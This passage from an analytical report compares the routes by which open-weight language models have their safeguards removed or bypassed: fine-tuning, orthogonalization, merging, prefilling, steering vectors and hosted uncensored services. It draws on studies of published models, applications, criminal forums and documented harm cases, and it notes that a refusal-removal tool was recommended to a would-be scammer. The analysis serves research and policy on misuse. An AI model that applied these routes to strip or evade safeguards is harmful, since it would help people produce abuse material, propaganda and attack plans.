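However, a programmer would have to adapt the program to each model, including new releases, because a steering vector fits only one model and a prefill strategy that works well on one can do badly on another. The attack would also work only inside that program, whereas a modified model works in any chat program, coding assistant or automated agent that accepts the file format. 10a Labs found that developers of such applications favour models that are easy to install.

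Customers of a hosted service need only a browser, because the operator does the technical work. In September 2026, SC Media reported on a company that sells access to open-weight models without safeguards, including a version of GLM-5.3, through a website and a programming interface. The company says the service is for security testing. It offered optional moderation but had not yet set up robust identity checks. 10a Labs describes another service, which commissioned its own modified model. The model's maker used both fine-tuning and orthogonalization, and other accounts later published 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. Hosted services therefore both use shared model files and lead to more of them.

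Both services rely on changed weights, although their operators control the software and could have used prefilling or steering instead. Cost may be part of the reason. An operator who relied on repeated attempts would also pay for the failed answers and would have to identify the successful one. A modified model that usually complies on the first attempt avoids both problems. Two services are little evidence of a general pattern, and an operator could add a prefill without customers noticing.

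Hosting matters most for the largest models. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), an article from Tech Against Terrorism, notes that a model with 2.8 trillion parameters is too large for home hardware. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would need 1.4 terabytes. The article treats this as a logistical barrier that falls once someone with enough hardware offers a version with its safeguards removed from a permissive country, and it calls for legal duties on companies that run models for others. Few hosts offered such versions in October 2025, when Sokhansanj found one modified model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

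A hosted service is also easier to stop than a file. It has an operator, a payment system and servers, so authorities can order it to close or to check its customers, and the operator can log requests. Customers give up the privacy of running a modified copy at home, which is one of its main attractions for people who want to hide what they are doing.

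## Which route appears in actual misuse

It is hard to observe what people do with models on private computers, so researchers count published models, the applications that run on them, and the cases that reach police, courts or companies that track online threats. Fine-tuning is the most common method in some of these counts and orthogonalization in others, while inference-time attacks barely appear in any.

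### Published models

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* sorted published models by how people had made them. The researchers collected 17,104 models from Hugging Face, with data up to July 2025, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored". Their classifier flagged 11,598 as lacking safeguards. Two security specialists read the descriptions, tags and configuration files of these models and identified the method used for 11,368.

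The researchers also gave 55 harmful requests to each of twelve models for each method, and to the models these came from. They counted a request as answered if the response contained none of 227 stock refusal phrases.

| Method | Models published | Requests answered | Requests answered by the models they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 1,620 | 77.6% | 20.6% |
| Orthogonalization | 548 | 68.0% | 12.5% |
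| Merging several models | 744 | 65.8% | 62.5% |
| Compression | 8,647 | 68.1% | 71.9% |

The four groups add up to more than 11,368, so some models must belong to two of them.

Compressed copies make up about three quarters of the total, but compression only repackages a model that already lacks safeguards. The merged models also answered about as many requests as the models they were merged from. Only fine-tuning and orthogonalization removed refusals, and by this count fine-tuned models outnumbered orthogonalized ones by three to one.

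That order seems to have reversed since the automated removal tool appeared. The counterterrorism consortium that spoke to NPR in 2026 found more orthogonalized models on Hugging Face than models modified in other ways. The two counts may not be directly comparable, because the newer one may include compressed copies.

The test results do not show that fine-tuning works better than orthogonalization. The fine-tuned models answered more requests than the orthogonalized ones, but the models they came from had also answered more before modification. Fine-tuning raised the share of requests answered by 57 percentage points and orthogonalization by 56. The ten-point gap between the modified models means little with only twelve models per method and refusals measured by counting refusal phrases. Two automated judges rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4o gave the fine-tuned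 models an average of 4.43 and the orthogonalized ones 4.32, and a Llama model gave both groups 4.40.

The "fine-tuned" group also mixes two kinds of training. Among the models that list their training data, 454 learned from data with harmful content and another 183 from data with the refusals and ethical objections removed. A base model trained on the second kind of data learns to follow instructions without learning to refuse, so nobody has to remove any safeguards.

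#### Downloads

The study includes any model without proper safeguards, whether or not someone removed them. Five of the ten most downloaded models it includes are base models, which never had refusal training. One of them, from the French company Mistral, has almost 20 million downloads. Two others in the top ten are Mistral's own chat models.

The models in the study averaged 15,461 downloads each, which implies about 179 million in total. The five base models account for roughly 50 million of these, or 28%. Most people who download a base model probably do so for ordinary purposes, such as training their own assistant, so these downloads are poor evidence of demand for modified models.

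*Uncensored AI in the Wild* used a narrower definition. Sokhansanj searched for words that suggest someone had altered a model's safeguards, and the repositories he found had 43 million downloads in total. One ordinary chat model from Alibaba had 38.4 million at the time. Modified models are therefore numerous but account for a small part of all open-weight use.

In his tests, modified models complied about four times as often as unmodified ones, which confirms that the labels usually reflect a real difference in behavior. However, the modified models still refused some requests, and one of the five unmodified models complied with 39% of the requests without any attack.

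The most compliant model in these tests was a merge, and others near the top combined orthogonalization with further fine-tuning. People who modify models can use both methods, so a count that gives each model a single label understates how often the two are combined.

### Models in applications

A published model may sit unused, so researchers have also looked for software and services that run on modified models.

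#### Web services

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* began with 853 web services that advertised uncensored AI in online directories. After filtering, 188 seemed to offer uncensored text generation. By checking settings pages, reading users' discussions and monitoring network traffic, the study could identify the underlying models for only 65 of them. Of those 65 services, 52 (80%) used at least one open-weight model without safeguards.

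This is probably the best available evidence of which route operators choose, because the researchers selected services by what they offered and looked at the models only afterwards. But the 80% depends on the study's broad definition, which includes some models that nobody modified. The other 13 services may have relied on instructions to ordinary models. Many of the 52 had that option too, since 71% of them also offered closed models or models with safeguards.

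Sexual role-play was the most common purpose, offered by 37 of the 52 services. Fifteen offered general uncensored chat, ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and eight offered sexual storytelling. Some services fell into more than one group. Two of the seven directories list only sexual chatbots, so the sample probably overstates the share of such services.

#### Open-source software

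The same researchers searched GitHub for the names of the models they had flagged and found 229 applications that ran on these models. Most were for private use and had harmless purposes. The researchers classed only 14 as built for malicious services, all of them for sexual role-play or storytelling.

The developer of an application that imitates Adolf Hitler fine-tuned a small model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The resulting model answered nearly all of 192 hateful requests, while two ordinary models refused over 90% of them. The developer started from a base model, which had no safeguards to remove, and the fine-tuning gave it Hitler's voice and writings.

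10a Labs searched GitHub more broadly, using words associated with such applications as well as model names, and covered a later period. It found 1,643 applications that run on modified models, recommend them or select them by default. Of these, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and 16% were document-processing programs.

GPT-5 classed 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on missing safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous, and some of these have a plausible legitimate use. According to SC Media, some cybersecurity firms find modified models valuable for simulating attackers, while others prefer to fine-tune existing models.

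The two studies' malicious shares, 6% and 25%, differ too much to treat either as a firm estimate. The studies used different definitions, and 10a Labs relied on a single pass by GPT-5, whereas two specialists reviewed the 229 applications by hand. Both studies counted projects without knowing how many people used them. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks), or seven each on average.

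#### The leading model family

One family of modified models powers 499 of the 1,643 applications, or 30%. 10a Labs describes the method for only one of these models, an edition that a hosting company commissioned. Its creator combined fine-tuning with orthogonalization to make it. But *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites the same creator for fine-tuning on data without refusals. The family therefore seems to come mainly from fine-tuning, though this is less certain for each individual model.

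If so, at least three in ten of these applications rely on fine-tuning, but developers may not have chosen the family for that reason. 10a Labs attributes the family's lead mainly to its inclusion in Ollama's default catalogue, which lets developers install it with one command. Ollama appears in the instructions of 43% of the applications, and direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in 14%.

Models from a different producer, the one with 192 originals, power only 109 applications, but those projects have 4,264 stars, the most for any group whose models 10a Labs could identify.

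The growth in applications also began before the automated removal tool existed. Developers created about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise accelerated in mid-2025, before the tool appeared that November, though the tool may have added to the growth later. 10a Labs links the rise to improvements in Ollama, but the only evidence is that the two happened at about the same time.

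Even in openly malicious applications, changing the model may be the smaller part of the work. 10a Labs describes a hacking assistant and a malware generator that the same GitHub user ran on a model from the leading family. Their malicious functions came from instructions, connected tools and the interface, with no further change to the model.

#### Criminal forums

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* also reports a search of three criminal forums for the names of the models it flagged. Of the 16,106 posts collected, only 32 concerned these models. Twenty advertised applications, and most of the others explained how to build a private version at home instead of paying for a criminal service.

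Some advertised services claimed to run on GPT-J, a base model. If that was true, the sellers needed no attack. The study also cites an earlier investigation of 212 malicious AI applications, which found that some ran on models without safeguards and others used jailbreak prompts.

### Documented harm

Far fewer cases involve actual or attempted harm, and most reports include little about how the person responsible got past a model's safeguards.

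#### A Russian influence network

The clearest case of a group turning to modified models is CopyCop, a Russian network that publishes political propaganda on fake news sites. In March 2024 the security company Recorded Future found it rewriting mainstream media articles for particular audiences, according to TNW's *LLMs have become a weapon of information warfare* (2024). At that stage CopyCop relied on carefully worded prompts.

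By September 2025, CopyCop was running models itself. In *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), Recorded Future identified two modified versions of Llama 3 8B that the network was "likely" using to write articles, and described the change as a move away from Western AI providers.

The two reports identify the models as uncensored but do not establish whether their makers used fine-tuning or orthogonalization. They do not show that the network needed a modified model. Much of the network's work is rewriting news with a political slant, which an ordinary model might do without an attack. Running any model privately, modified or not, would have hidden the work from a provider.

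#### Sexual content involving children

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* describes a web service for erotic role-play with more than 14,000 active users. Journalists reported that it contained role-play prompts associated with child sexual abuse. The service prohibits such prompts and has begun to remove them, but some users have tried to evade the rules. The researchers concluded from users' discussions that the operator had renamed two compressed models to hide their origin. Both belong to the most common model family in the 10a Labs count, so this case probably involves fine-tuning.

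The evidence that misuse involves changing a model's weights is stronger for image models. Bengio and colleagues state in their 2025 update that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Sokhansanj, who left image models out of his study, notes that they tend to have far fewer parameters than language models, so people more often run and modify them at home.

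But image models are a poor guide to how people misuse text models. Someone who wants a model to depict a particular person generally has to fine-tune it to teach it that person's appearance, a practice common enough that users moved thousands of such models to Hugging Face in 2025. Someone who wants text often only needs to stop the model from refusing. Many image models also generate the whole picture gradually from noise, so they have no opening words to prefill.

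People also try to make such images on hosted services. In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man with criminal charges pending, alleging that he had used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images of adults and children. IBTimes UK's *xAI Sues Grok User Already Charged with CSAM* (2026) reports the company's claim that he opened accounts under false identities and reworded his requests when Grok refused them. If the claims are true, he relied on prompting, without access to the model's weights.

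#### Extremism and fraud

According to NPR, the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, reported that a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an explosive attack on a well-known American building. The report does not confirm that the person used such a model, identify the model, or explain how its maker removed the safeguards.

NPR also describes a cybercrime forum post in which someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards. Another user recommended the automated orthogonalization tool. The exchange is direct evidence that the tool has reached people with criminal aims, but not that anyone used it for a scam. The example came from Alice, an AI security company that was also studying the tool's popularity, so its researchers were more likely to notice this recommendation than advice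 about prefilling.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of plots and attacks in which someone used AI for operational help. By July 2026 it contained more than 30 cases, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The totals do not separate the cases by route, and AI did not necessarily cause the linked deaths.

The organisation's own tests suggest that many plotters would not need to attack the model. Across 27 models, nearly all unmodified, compliance rose from 17% to 42% when the stated reason for a request was research instead of an explicit wish to cause harm. Two modified models in the sample complied with 89% and 100% of all requests, so someone who fails with an ordinary model has a reason to try a modified one.

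#### The cases sorted by route

| Case | Route | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CopyCop in 2024 | Prompting | Analysis by a security company |
| CopyCop in 2025 | Weight change, method unknown | "Likely", according to the same company |
| Erotic role-play service | Probably fine-tuning | Researchers' reading of users' discussions |
| Child sexual abuse images | Mostly modified open-weight image models | Expert review of several sources |
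| Grok user in South Carolina | Prompting a hosted model | Allegations in a lawsuit |
| Islamic State supporter | Unknown, described as "uncensored" | The person's own claim |
| Question about scam calls | Orthogonalization recommended | No evidence of use |
| Criminal chat services using GPT-J | Base model, no attack needed | Sellers' claims |

None of these cases involves a confirmed inference-time attack or the confirmed use of an orthogonalized text model to cause harm. NPR does report that several accounts on the social network X said they had used orthogonalized models to make pornography, which is not necessarily illegal. Fine-tuning has the best-established link to harm, largely because of image models.

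### Why inference-time attacks are missing from the record

Most of these studies cannot count attacks that use a prefill or a changed temperature, because the user downloads the developer's original model and Hugging Face records an ordinary download. A steering vector is a file, but a user can calculate one locally and never publish it.

The application counts have the same problem. Both GitHub searches looked for the names of modified models, and 10a Labs added words that people associate with uncensored AI. An application that adds a prefill to an official model could easily contain none of these names or words. Even where the researchers monitored a web service's traffic, the operator could have added the prefill on its own server, where they could not see it.

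Police records overrepresent hosted services because the companies that run them report their users. xAI said in its lawsuit that it made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases in 2026, which led to at least 244 arrests, according to CNA's *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026). Florida authorities charged a woman after Anthropic reported alleged threats in her conversation with its chatbot Claude, according to IBTimes UK's *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years* (2026). Running a model on a private computer leads to no such reports, whether the user changes the weights or the software.

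#### How large the distortion could be

Let dₘ be the chance that a case with a modified model ends up in a public record that identifies the route, and dᵣ the same chance for an inference-time attack. Then

recorded ratio = true ratio × (dₘ / dᵣ),

where each ratio is the number of cases with modified models divided by the number with inference-time attacks.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases of misuse, 200 with modified models and 800 with inference-time attacks. If one in ten of the first group and one in 200 of the second end up in such a record, the public sees 20 cases with modified models and four with inference-time attacks. Modified models then make up 83% of the recorded cases but only 20% of the real ones. (These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody has measured dₘ or dᵣ.)

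The few documented cases cannot correct for this. Three of them involve someone running a text model that the source describes as modified or uncensored: CopyCop in 2025, the role-play service and the Islamic State supporter. Suppose that all three accounts are accurate and that the cases are a random sample of what gets recorded. Finding no inference-time attacks among three cases still allows, at the usual 95% confidence level, for a share as high as

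1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

among recorded cases. If inference-time attacks are also ten times less likely to be recorded, their real share could be as high as 94%. These cases are therefore compatible with almost any division between the routes.

Other biases exaggerate the role of modified models. Anyone can publish one, and many repositories may have hardly any users. Journalists and security companies search for the word "uncensored", and people selling criminal services have a reason to claim their model has no limits. Weight changes therefore appear more often in the record partly because people advertise them.

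#### How far a claim of dominance can go

Even apart from these counts, modified models probably account for much of the misuse of open-weight text models, because they need no special software and one person can modify a model for many others to use. The 52 web services fit this explanation. Their operators controlled the software and could have used prefilling on ordinary models, but they usually offered models without safeguards. Most of these services sell erotic role-play, though, and someone planning a crime at home may choose differently.

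The evidence suggests that changes to the weights dominate the visible misuse of open-weight models, but it does not show what share of all misuse they account for. Among these changes, fine-tuning leads in image abuse and probably in the best-known applications, while orthogonalization leads among recently published text models.

Police could reduce the uncertainty in this comparison by recording what they find on seized computers. An investigator can check whether a model file matches the developer's original with the fingerprints or signatures that companies already use to detect altered copies. If the file matches and the saved conversations contain harmful answers, the user got those answers without changing the stored weights, through prompting, an inference-time attack, a separate adapter or the model's own failure to refuse. The software's settings and logs might show which.
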